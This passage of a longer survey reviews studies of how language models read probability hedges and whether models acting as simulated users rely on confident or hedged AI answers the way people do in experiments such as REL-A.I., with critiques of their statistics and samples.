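Models from 2025 and 2026 still rank probability words in the same order as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models, from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give probabilities for 11 expressions. The models matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but most gave higher numbers than people did for the other words. The largest gap was again for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Such a model would take "it's possible that the clinic is open" to mean the odds are about even, whereas many people would think they should ring first.

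Models also rate opposite words more symmetrically than people do. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, close to the 100 expected of exact opposites. Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift. It also produced some strange errors. In several trials, one small model judged how likely it was that anyone would type the text of the prompt, so it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

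Whole sentences are harder than single words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human confidence ratings for sentences with varied hedges and had several models rate the same sentences. The best of these models, GPT-5, had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 13.5 points, compared with 7.1 for a much smaller model that they trained on human ratings. However, before the comparison, they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each confidence level and kept only the 1,622 of 10,000 sentences that still had at least three ratings. This removed much of the disagreement that a simulated audience ought to reproduce.

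A model can also understand a hedge differently from how it uses one. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each, and used them to interpret the hedges in models' own answers. The human readings usually helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues then calculated what number to assign each hedge to predict a model's correctness. An evaluator can use those numbers to judge how far to believe a model when it says "possible", but they don't show what the model would take a person to mean by the word, which a simulated reader has to get right.

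### Has the leak shrunk?

The evidence on newer models comes from related tasks, because studies such as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* present hedging words without statements that could be true or false. Nguyen and Salim (2026) ran the closest test in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models said yes less often when X was false, by 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember".

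With "I seriously doubt" the gap reversed, and the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. Leakage would produce this reversal, since a model that thinks a claim is false will readily agree that the user doubts it. Nguyen and Salim classified a sample of the models' written reasoning and found that about 43% of it consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, the models were right about the user's belief in only 25% of the cases where they mainly checked the claim, compared with 76% of the rest.

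On false claims, accuracy for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" averaged 48% with the ordinary prompt. It rose to 81% when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37% when the models were told to check them. The models could therefore report someone else's belief, but were often judging whether the claim was true instead. An evaluator could tell a simulated reader not to check facts, though even with that instruction nearly a fifth of the answers on false claims were wrong. Nguyen and Salim asked for a yes or no rather than a probability, so comparing their gaps with Belem and colleagues' 7 points can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

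The strongest proprietary models do much better on a related problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) had models speak as characters who couldn't hear or understand something said near them, although the words were in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to tell a companion what they said. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted mentions of the other version's fact from mentions of the scene's own.

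By this measure, 11 open-weight models used what was said 67% of the time when the character couldn't understand it and 72% of the time when the character couldn't hear it. Most of them answered correctly when Zhang asked separately whether the character had understood, but they used the hidden fact just as often in the scenes where they answered correctly. Among proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used speech in a language the character didn't know 26% of the time on a low reasoning setting and 3% on a high one.

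These good results depended partly on incidental features of the prompt. Changing the layout of the scene's data alone raised the leak rate of Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, from 0 to 62%. Combining four such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21%, without changing the character's situation. An evaluator who finds no leak with one prompt should therefore rewrite it and test again. Zhang stopped the leak by leaving out of the prompt whatever the character couldn't perceive, but this can't remove what a model learned in training, such as the capital of Peru.

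The leak has probably shrunk in the best proprietary models and remains large in many open-weight ones, but the evidence for the proprietary models comes from overheard speech in fictional scenes. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat Belem and colleagues' comparison of true and false statements on current models. They would also need to repeat it in other languages. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's readings differed from those of Americans when the prompts were in Chinese, and note that cultural differences alone might explain this.

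### From a meaning to a choice

Even a perfect reading of a hedge doesn't determine what a person does next. Consider someone who takes "likely" to mean a 75% chance that an answer is right. If checking costs c and acting on a wrong answer costs L, a person who wanted only to keep the expected cost down would accept the answer without checking when

(1 − p) × L < c

where p is the chance that the answer is right. Suppose checking a shop's opening hours takes 5 minutes. If a wasted trip costs 10 minutes, the expected loss from accepting is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes, and checking isn't worth it. If the trip costs an hour, the expected loss is 15 minutes, and it is. The word means the same in both cases, but the choice changes.

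People don't usually calculate whether to rely on a hedged answer or check it, and they differ in how much they mind being wrong, how tedious they find checking and how much they think they already know. Habits of speech also affect the choice. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people choose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up. They were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely, than in English. To predict those choices, a simulated reader would have to account for both the probability a hedge expresses and the weight the person being simulated gives it.

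## How people rely on confident and hedged answers

A handful of experiments have measured whether people accept a hedged answer or check it, most of them with only a few dozen people per condition. A simulated reader has to match their results, so it matters which of those results have appeared in more than one sample.

### An answer without a hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) began *Relying on the Unreliable* by collecting phrases that models use to express certainty or doubt. They put 284 exam questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found 76 phrases that express certainty and 105 that express doubt. Only about 5% of answers contained any such phrase unless the prompt encouraged it. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

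The researchers then showed the most common phrases to 25 people in the United States, as the opening words of answers from an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about little-known capitals, such as Palau's, and chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later. The researchers hid the answers themselves, so people had to decide mostly from Marvin's wording.

People relied on 89% of the confident openings, 86% of the plain ones, such as "The answer is...", and 10% of the hedged ones. They evidently treat an answer without a hedge as confident, and models usually answered without hedging. This may be one reason readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* overestimated the models.

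The averages are more reliable than the figures for single phrases. Each of the 25 people saw each phrase once, so one person's choice moves a phrase's rate by 4 points, which is the difference between "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%). The standard error of a rate near 84% is about 7 points. A simulation that gave 75% for "I am sure it's" might be no further from 84% than a second group of 25 people would be.

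People disagreed most about phrases that expressed moderate confidence. When Marvin said "I believe it's", 64% of them relied on it, compared with 68% for "It is likely it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". If simulated readers were identical and always made the same choice, the figure for each of these phrases would be either 0% or 100%.

### Early overconfidence

In the second part of the study, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each. This time they saw Marvin's full answers and learned the result of their choice after each round. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so anyone who always or never relied on him would finish with zero points.

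For one group, Marvin sounded confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. These people chose well 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds and then used hedges properly. This group started at 66% but reached 98% in the later rounds. The third group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They started at 76% and reached only 86%, although Marvin's wording in the last 30 rounds was as reliable as in the other groups.

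The false confidence also made this group more likely to rely on hedged answers. It relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the comparison group, even though every hedged answer it saw was wrong. A simulated reader that is shown each answer in isolation can't reproduce this effect, which depends on what happened several rounds earlier.

The groups were small, but the contrast has some outside support. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues in which the system gave its confidence in numbers, and people also recovered more easily from an underconfident system than from an overconfident one. The 97% is probably too high for people in general, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude inattentive ones. That rule would also exclude people who paid attention but misread the hedges.

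### Preferring an answer and relying on it

The hedges helped people in the game, but annotators tend to mark hedged answers down. Developers train chatbots partly on pairs of texts in which an annotator has chosen the better one. In four collections of such pairs, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators did not favour certainty either.

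These differences are small, and annotators may have rejected wrong answers, which are more likely to contain hedges. Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test by scoring opening phrases with no answer attached. They used a reward model, which learns from annotators' choices how to score new answers. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

A reward model is a kind of model judge, but these reward-model scores would be a poor guide to how much people rely on an answer. Scores differed more between plain and confident openings (3.2) than between confident and hedged ones (2.7), yet people relied almost equally on answers with plain and confident openings and rarely on hedged ones. An evaluator who chose wordings by such scores would tend to remove the hedges that had helped people avoid wrong answers.

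### The REL-A.I. task

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues turned the game into a method for comparing AI agents. It works as follows:

1. The participant plays a trivia game with an AI agent.
2. A question appears, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?"
3. Below it are the opening words of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". The answer itself never appears.
4. The participant either relies on the agent or chooses to look the answer up later.
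5. Relying on a right answer gains points, relying on a wrong one loses points, and looking it up scores zero. Participants know that their pay doesn't depend on the score.

Each participant plays with several agents in one sitting, then rates each agent on qualities such as how competent it seemed. People differ so much in how they read hedges that comparing one person's choices across agents gives a clearer result than comparing different people. One of the three experiments tested a friendly greeting. Each experiment had 50 new participants and 60 or 90 questions.

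The first experiment tested whether how confidently an agent usually speaks changes how people interpret its words. Participants met two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I think it's..." for 20 of the questions. For the other 10, one agent used confident phrases and the other used hedges.

| | Usually confident agent | Usually hesitant agent |
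|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident phrases | 95% | not used |
| Reliance on moderate phrases | 52% | 57% |
| Reliance on hedges | not used | 10% |
| Reliance on all 30 answers | 67% | 41% |
| Competence rating, out of 5 | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Would work with it again | 74% | 40% |

People relied on the moderate phrases more when they came from the hesitant agent. (The paper's text gives the rates as 49% and 54% rather than 52% and 57%, but the gap is 5 points either way.) A likely explanation is the contrast with the agent's other answers. "I think it's..." sounds doubtful from an agent that often says it is certain, and fairly confident from one that often says it isn't sure. Earlier research on human conversation also found that listeners quickly adjust to how a particular speaker uses such phrases.

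Participants rated the hesitant agent as less competent, and fewer wanted to work with it again, yet they relied on it more when it used the same words as the confident agent. A simulated reader that inferred reliance directly from a general impression of the agent would therefore predict the opposite.

The evidence for the 5-point gap is weaker than it looks. Zhou and colleagues report a t statistic of 62, which would rule out chance, but its 1,998 degrees of freedom suggest that they ran the test on 1,000 resampled averages for each agent. Resampling more times increases t without adding any people. Dividing 62 by the square root of 1,000 corrects for this and gives about 2, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is plausible, but the evidence comes from one sample of 50 people.

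The largest differences for single phrases deserve even more caution. Participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." 20% more often when the hesitant agent used it. With 50 people, the standard error of such a difference is about 10 points, so the largest of 20 differences could easily be that big by chance even if the true shift for every phrase were 5 points.

### The subject of the question

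In another REL-A.I. experiment, participants played with five agents, each of which answered questions on one subject.

| Reliance by subject | Confident phrases | Moderate phrases | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90% | 59% | 15% |
| Abstract algebra | 87% | 60% | 12% |
| Philosophy | 89% | 53% | 6% |
| World religion | 84% | 51% | 7% |
| Law | 83% | 50% | 7% |

Reliance was generally higher in the two mathematical subjects. The relative difference was largest for hedged answers, with people about twice as likely to disregard a hedge in college mathematics as in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. People may instead expect a mathematical answer to be harder to look up than a fact about religion. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

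The published results come from the subjects in the table above, so a simulation of this experiment needs to use those. Zhou and colleagues list different subjects in their overview of the experiments (accounting, psychology, law, clinical knowledge and trivia), but an appendix explains that these belonged to a pilot experiment.

The pilot gives a second look at the effect. People relied on moderate phrases 58% of the time in accounting and 56% in clinical knowledge, which included calculations of drug doses, but 52% in trivia and law. Psychology, at 56%, fits this pattern less well. Law was in both experiments, and its three reliance rates differed by no more than about 2 points from one experiment to the other. This comparison is a rare direct indication of how closely one group of people reproduces another's results on this task, and a simulated reader could hardly be expected to match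 people's results more closely.

### Different people, different levels

Rathi and colleagues repeated the task with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 geography questions in that language and 30 in English. In every language, participants relied more on confident phrases than on moderate or hedged ones. This is the best-established result in this literature, and any simulated reader should reproduce it.

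The level of reliance varied much more. In English, Rathi and colleagues' participants relied on 66% of confident phrases, compared with about 90% in the two earlier studies. Rathi and colleagues recruited bilingual people and took their phrases from newer models, and either change might explain the drop. A simulation that gave 90% would match Zhou and colleagues' participants but overestimate reliance among Rathi and colleagues' participants by 24 points, so an evaluator who cares about levels needs to know which population the simulation represents.

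Comparing different groups of speakers can also be misleading. Participants relied on 55% of confident phrases in French, well below the 66% average for English. But the French speakers relied on phrases in both languages about equally, which suggests that they also relied less on the agent in English. The Japanese speakers relied more on phrases in Japanese than in English, whether the phrases were confident, moderate or hedged, but this result comes from a single group of 45 people.

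Rathi and colleagues combined these rates with the models' error rates to estimate how often confident wording leads people into mistakes:

overreliance risk = P(rely | confident phrase) × P(wrong | confident phrase)

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 11.3% of its confident answers to exam questions in English, which gives a risk of 0.663 × 0.113, or 7.5%. In Japanese, the risk was 0.789 × 0.149, or 11.7%. Each confident answer was therefore riskier in Japanese, even though GPT-4o hedged more often in that language.

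The multiplication assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. That holds when the answer is hidden, but when people can see it, some will recognise a mistake and reject it, so the true risk could be lower. More generally, because the REL-A.I. task hides the answer, it measures how people respond to wording but not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones expressed with the same confidence.

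### First-person hedges in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on hedged answers. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without seeing responses from a fictional search engine built on a language model. The responses expressed uncertainty in different ways, and the researchers measured participants' answers and how much they said they trusted the system.

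*I'm Not Sure, But* found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered participants' confidence in the system, reduced overreliance, and made participants' own answers more accurate. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence for hedging than the trivia games provide, because a hedge that just made people reject more answers, right and wrong alike, wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

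First-person wording had more effect than impersonal wording, but the reason is unclear. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar comparison while developing REL-A.I., but found the pronoun's effect hard to isolate because "I'm certain it's..." and "It's certain it's..." also differ in meaning. Several experiments show that hedges reduce reliance, but the evidence that first-person hedges reduce it more on medical questions comes from a single sample. A simulated reader that responded equally to both kinds of hedge would not reproduce this difference.

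### Assistants that are consistently wrong

These experiments all tested how people respond to an agent's words, while Jones and colleagues tested whether people also learn from its mistakes. Their four experiments included 123, 128, 420 and 386 people after exclusions, some of whom acted as advisers. In the main conditions, participants discussed five questions with an AI assistant, which always argued against the answer they had given on the last question. The table shows how often they switched to the assistant's answer on that question, depending on its record over the first four.

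| Participant's own answer to the last question | Feedback | People | Assistant always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Yes | 106 | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and right | No | 97 | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 140 | 90% | 55% | not tested |

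When people received feedback, they relied less on an assistant with a worse record. This held in all three experiments that tested it, among both students and American adults recruited online. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, but this result appeared only twice, both times among students at one American university.

Even with feedback, people who were unsure of their own answer followed the assistant 61% of the time after it had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that, on average, people had about a 40% chance of changing their answers to these questions without any advice. The assistant therefore still had some influence, though much less than one with a good record.

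People also trusted the AI assistant before they had seen how accurate it was. In the fourth experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. Four right answers in a row raised the figure for AI to only 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase, while a mixed record lowered it to 55%. A simulated user that started out cautious and slowly came to trust a good assistant would not match these participants, who started out trusting and became less so after a mixed record.

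Participants' ratings of the assistants were sometimes more accurate than their decisions about whether to follow them. In the first experiment, they rated the assistant that was always wrong only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but followed it on most of the final questions. In the second, which had no feedback, participants said the assistant with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they were no more likely to follow it. A simulated user that reported low trust and then consistently acted on it would appear more sensible than these participants were.

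Reliance also depends on what readers already believe. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message from the AI that presented a wrong answer as correct. They were on average 95% confident in their own answer, which was right, and only 17% switched to the AI's. Zhou and colleagues' participants, who mostly had no idea of the answer, relied on 86% of plain openings. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a simulated reader needs a realistic level of prior knowledge for its response to a plain statement to be informative.

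People's confidence in their own answers also affected whether they could resist false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the truth of the AI's argument was independent of its record. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was only about 1 point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. However, 45% of the answers that participants had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

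Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, whereas those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not, even though they answered more questions correctly at the start. A researcher who expects a simulated reader to resist bad arguments about physics because it was given a physics background is assuming a link that these experiments did not find.

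### Beyond the game

A simulated reader that matched all of these results would match what people do in short experiments, where little depends on the choice. In the game with full answers, a person who thinks an answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points from relying on it and none from looking it up. Relying therefore pays whenever p is above 50%. Most people take phrases such as "It's likely..." to mean better than even odds, yet in REL-A.I. they relied on moderate phrases only a little over half the time. If gains and losses in REL-A.I. were also equal, its participants were more cautious than the scoring called for, and a simulated reader that tried to maximise its points would rely on the agent too often.

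Checking takes no effort in these games, because participants only say that they will look the answer up later. With a real chatbot, they would have to open another page and read it. The 10% reliance on hedged answers therefore probably underestimates everyday reliance, because many people who mean to check an answer won't do so.

The stakes were also low, since points didn't affect pay in REL-A.I. and Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy. People should check answers more when the stakes are higher and less when checking takes real effort, but none of these experiments varied both, so we can't tell which matters more.

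The longest game had only 106 questions, and the conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment averaged just over a minute. People who use a chatbot for months may have hundreds of conversations with it and occasionally discover by chance that it was wrong. It is unknown whether such sporadic feedback is enough to teach people when to rely on the chatbot, because these experiments gave participants either the correct answer after every question or no feedback at all.

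## Whether simulated users rely on answers as people do

Wang and Hu compared simulated users directly with people by repeating part of REL-A.I., an experiment in which people either relied on an AI agent's hidden answer or chose to look the answer up themselves. Most of the simulated users relied more on confident phrases than on hedges, as people do, but their rates of reliance on each were far from people's.

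### Repeating REL-A.I.

The REL-A.I. paper lists 90 questions, 18 on each of five subjects, and 15 human reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and type of phrase (confident, moderate or hedged). It does not include individual participants' choices or show which phrase went with which question. Wang and Hu kept the questions and assigned the phrases themselves, in the original proportions of four confident, ten moderate and four hedged phrases per subject.

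Wang and Hu measured simulated choices in two ways. In the first, a model saw a question, the agent's specialty and the opening words of the agent's answer, then replied "rely" or "look up". Each choice took place in a new conversation. Replies were partly random, so the researchers ran the full set of questions 48 times on each of four small models.

The second method offered the same choice as options A and B, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter. This captures leanings that a single reply would hide, since a model that is 43% likely to rely counts as 43% rather than as a yes or a no. Models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for, so Wang and Hu asked everything twice with the meanings swapped, and averaged the results:

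simulated reliance = ½ × [P(A) when A means rely + P(B) when B means rely]

This precaution was necessary because swapping the letters changed a model's reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average, and by as much as 25 points for one combination of subject and phrase. Wang and Hu used this method on four models, the largest of which, Qwen 72B, has 72 billion parameters.

### Right order, wrong levels

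The results for college mathematics show how differently simulated users can fail.

| College mathematics | Reliance on confident phrases | Reliance on hedges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.6% | 75.5 points |
| Phi 3.5 mini (sampled replies) | 94.8% | 83.3% | 11.5 points |
| Mistral Small (probabilities) | 43.2% | 13.5% | 29.7 points |
| Qwen 72B (probabilities) | 55.2% | 0.9% | 54.3 points |

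Phi 3.5 mini relied on almost every answer. Its reliance rate was within 5 points of people's when answers used confident phrases, but hedging hardly reduced that rate. Mistral Small relied on hedged answers almost exactly as often as people did, but it relied on fewer than half of the confident ones. Testing only one type of phrase could therefore have made either model look like an excellent simulated reader.

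People relied on hedged answers 77 percentage points less often than on confident ones, averaged over the five subjects. The difference was 35 points for Qwen 72B, 32 for Mistral Small and 16 for Phi 3.5 mini. The direction was right, but an evaluator who used these models to decide whether a hedge was worth adding would have underestimated its effect by more than half.

Qwen 72B ranked the 15 conditions much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its average error was 30.9 points. Rank correlation ignores the distances between conditions. In every subject, Qwen 72B relied most on confident phrases and least on hedges, as people did. But people's reliance on confident phrases ranged only from 83% to 90% across subjects, while Qwen 72B's ranged from 2% in law to 63% in abstract algebra.

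Even the rank correlation of 0.87 is lower than a simple rule would achieve. People relied on every group of confident phrases more than on any group of moderate ones, and on every group of moderate phrases more than on any group of hedges, so ranking the groups by confidence alone, ignoring the subject, would give a correlation of 0.94. The error of 30.9 points is also larger than the 27.2 points from guessing people's overall average for all 15 conditions, although that guess has the advantage of using the human results. Mistral Small had the lowest error of the models tested by the second method, at 22.5 points.

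### Differences between subjects

Wang and Hu tested whether simulated users also relied on the agent more in the mathematical subjects by comparing each pair of subjects for each type of phrase, which gives 30 differences. With confident phrases, for example, people relied on the agent 6.8 points more in college mathematics than in law. The same difference was 9.8 points for Mistral Small and 53.4 for Qwen 72B.

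Mistral Small had the lowest average error of the four models tested by the second method, at 8.3 points. Predicting no difference gave a smaller error of 4.6 points, and a second human sample would give an estimated 3.5. Resampling the questions put Mistral Small's error between 6.9 and 9.9 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain why it did worse than predicting no difference.

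Increasing model size did not reduce the error, which was 9.1 points for Qwen 7B and about 20 for both larger Qwen models. Qwen 0.5B, the smallest model, had the lowest error in the study. It chose to look up the answer every time, so it showed no differences between subjects and matched the no-difference rule exactly.

A simulated user might misjudge the size of these differences and still show which subject people rely on more. The human data allow only a weak test of this, because only eight of the 30 differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. All eight were between one of the two mathematical subjects and one of the other three. Qwen 7B got the direction right in seven of the eight, but when Wang and Hu shuffled the subject names in every possible way, 12 of the 120 arrangements did at least as well. Mistral Small got only four right, despite its smaller average error.

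### Swapping the agent's specialty

In REL-A.I., the agent's specialty always matched the subject of the question. If people rely more on a mathematics agent answering mathematics questions, they may be responding to the specialty, the questions or the combination. Wang and Hu separated these explanations by showing three of their models every question with each of the five specialties. With three types of phrase and both orders of the options, this made 2,700 prompts per model.

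Mistral Small relied on agents 13.3 points more when their specialty matched the question than when it didn't. On philosophy questions, for example, it relied on the philosophy agent 53% of the time and on the algebra agent 30%. Averaged over all 90 questions with confident phrases, however, it relied on the mathematics agent only 0.4 points less than on the law agent, because a mathematics specialty made it rely on the agent more for mathematics questions and less for questions about religion.

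The benefit of a matching specialty was 23.7 points for Qwen 72B and 6.9 for Qwen 7B. When the agent hedged, the benefit was at most 2.4 points in all three models, though two of them hardly relied on hedged answers anyway.

Relying more on an expert in the right field seems reasonable, and people may do the same. But REL-A.I. never showed people a mismatched agent, so there is no human result to compare these figures with. The questions also made a large difference. Qwen 72B relied on only 13% of the philosophy agent's confident answers to philosophy questions, but on 63% of the algebra agent's confident answers to algebra questions. This may be because some questions are easier for the model, but Wang and Hu did not test which questions the models could answer on their own.

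### Adding personas

To make simulated users more realistic, Wang and Hu wrote eight personas that varied in how familiar the user was with trivia, whether they usually checked answers and how much they used chatbots. They then repeated the first method with equal numbers of each persona.

| Phi 3.5 mini | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the 15 reliance rates | 37.8 points | 20.0 points |
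| Average error in differences between subjects | 10.3 points | 17.2 points |
| Drop in reliance from confident phrases to hedges (people: 77 points) | 16 points | 47 points |

The personas made Phi 3.5 mini rely much less on hedged answers, which brought it closer to people overall. But its reliance fell more in philosophy (from 73% to 19%) than in world religion (from 93% to 54%), which widened the gap between these subjects from 19 to 35 points. Among people, that gap was less than 1 point.

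The personas would therefore help someone testing the effect of hedges but mislead someone comparing subjects. They also barely affected the other three models. Qwen 0.5B still looked everything up, even when playing someone who doesn't check answers.

Personas can't make the results representative unless their mix resembles the population of real users. Wang and Hu gave their eight personas equal shares, but real users who always check answers may be rare.

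### How much the result can bear

The way Wang and Hu asked for a choice may have mattered as much as the model. When Qwen 7B replied in words, it relied on 5% of confident answers in college mathematics and 30% in world religion. When it chose between letters, it relied on 37% in mathematics and 0.4% in religion. The two methods also differed in their exact phrases and in which questions those phrases accompanied, so the answer format may not be the only cause. Still, an evaluator would conclude that users trust AI more on religion if the model replied in words, but more on mathematics if it chose between letters.

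The second method also had a technical weakness. Computers often process prompts together in a batch, and changing the batch altered the probabilities for identical prompts. The average change was less than half a point, but for one prompt to Qwen 7B it was more than 21 points.

The missing record of which phrase went with which question matters less for the main findings, because the large errors remained in the second method, where every question appeared with all three types of phrase. The small human sample cannot explain the errors either. Wang and Hu estimate that the reliance rates of two samples of 50 people would differ by about 2.5 points, far less than their best model's error of 22.5 points. Even Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants relied on confident English phrases 66% of the time, well above Mistral Small's average of 43%.

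The human evidence is much weaker for differences between subjects, where the effects are only a few points and come from a single table. The estimate for a second human sample also treats each participant's 90 choices as independent. The true benchmark could be higher or lower than 3.5 points.

The most important limit of Wang and Hu's study is that it used only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, none of which was close to the frontier when the study appeared in October 2026. The results are good evidence against using these models to measure reliance, but they don't show how well the best current models would do.

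A frontier model could also reproduce the human results of REL-A.I. from memory, since they are public and may be in its training data. Shao and colleagues checked for this in their own simulation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the published experiments in all 20 attempts, although it did not reproduce the key figure that participants were told. A convincing repeat of REL-A.I. would need new human data that could not be in the model's training data.

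### Tests of newer models

Tests of newer models have so far used related tasks. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) had 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, take the place of participants in an earlier study of AI advice. The simulated participants judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, either without AI advice or with advice and one of two kinds of explanation. One kind listed how much each fact about the person had influenced the AI's prediction, and the other showed two similar people with their real incomes and the AI's predictions for them.

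The original experiment, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), found that examples were better at helping people rely on the AI appropriately, partly because they exposed its weaknesses. If the AI had been wrong about both similar people in the examples, participants had good reason to doubt its prediction for the new person.

People were most accurate with examples, less accurate without advice and least accurate with the list of influences. All 14 models' orders correlated positively with this one, and four matched it exactly. This is encouraging, but with only three conditions, a random order would correlate positively half the time. For six models, including GPT-5.5, the uncertainty interval extended below zero. The models also saw the same cases and probably learned from similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14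 independent results would be.

Kenny and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers, which depends on the simulated participant's own knowledge as well as on how it uses advice. This was a problem in a second task, identifying someone's profession from a short biography, because the models were so accurate on their own that advice could improve their accuracy only slightly. The problem is likely to be worse with more capable models.

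Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found a similar problem using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. In the conversations Huang selected, the assistant had either challenged or agreed with the user's opinion. Several models wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared these messages with the real users' replies. Users counted as pushing back if they doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

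| Share of replies that pushed back | Assistant judged right | Assistant judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna, after a challenge | 21% | 49% |
| Real users, after agreement | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna, after agreement | 16% | 58% |

GPT-6 Luna pushed back against challenges about as often as real users did when the assistant was right, but about twice as often as they did when it was wrong. Users can also decline to rely on an answer without pushing back, by silently ignoring it or checking it elsewhere. Still, an evaluator who used Luna to study overreliance would probably greatly overestimate how many mistakes real users catch.

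The figures for agreement are stranger, because in those cases Luna disputed the opinion of the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

These results are less certain than they appear in the table, because a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled whether the assistant was right and whether each reply pushed back. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness instead for a sample of 150 challenges, both real users and Luna pushed back about twice as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right (27% against 14% for real users, and 50% against 25% for Luna). By those labels, Luna pushed back too often whether the assistant was right or wrong, but its sensitivity to errors was less unusual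 than under GPT-6.1 Sol's labels.

Other simulators behaved differently. Real users pushed back more often after a challenge (20.5%) than after agreement (8.2%), while Luna pushed back equally often in both cases (27.1%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by nearly as much as real users did between the two cases, but they pushed back much too often, with Sonnet doing so after half of all challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back slightly less than real users. Choosing a different simulator could therefore change an evaluation's conclusion even if the assistant stayed the same.

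Huang also tried telling Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew. The difference in pushback between wrong and right answers fell from 41 to 31 points, mostly because Luna stopped correcting its own character. Its pushback against wrong challenges fell only from 54% to 52%. Showing Luna real users' messages from similar conversations made its overall rate more realistic but did not make it respond to challenges as people do.

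Asking simulated users what they know is a poor way to check whether they are following an instruction to act as if they didn't know something. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), simulated users who were told they had never heard of certain real items never claimed to know them in 96 questions. But the same model also rates the items, and it can follow the instruction when asked what it knows yet fail to follow it when giving ratings. The paper therefore compares ratings of real items with ratings of closely matched twins, which can reveal whether the model's knowledge is affecting its ratings even when there is no right answer.

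### Believing and sharing false claims

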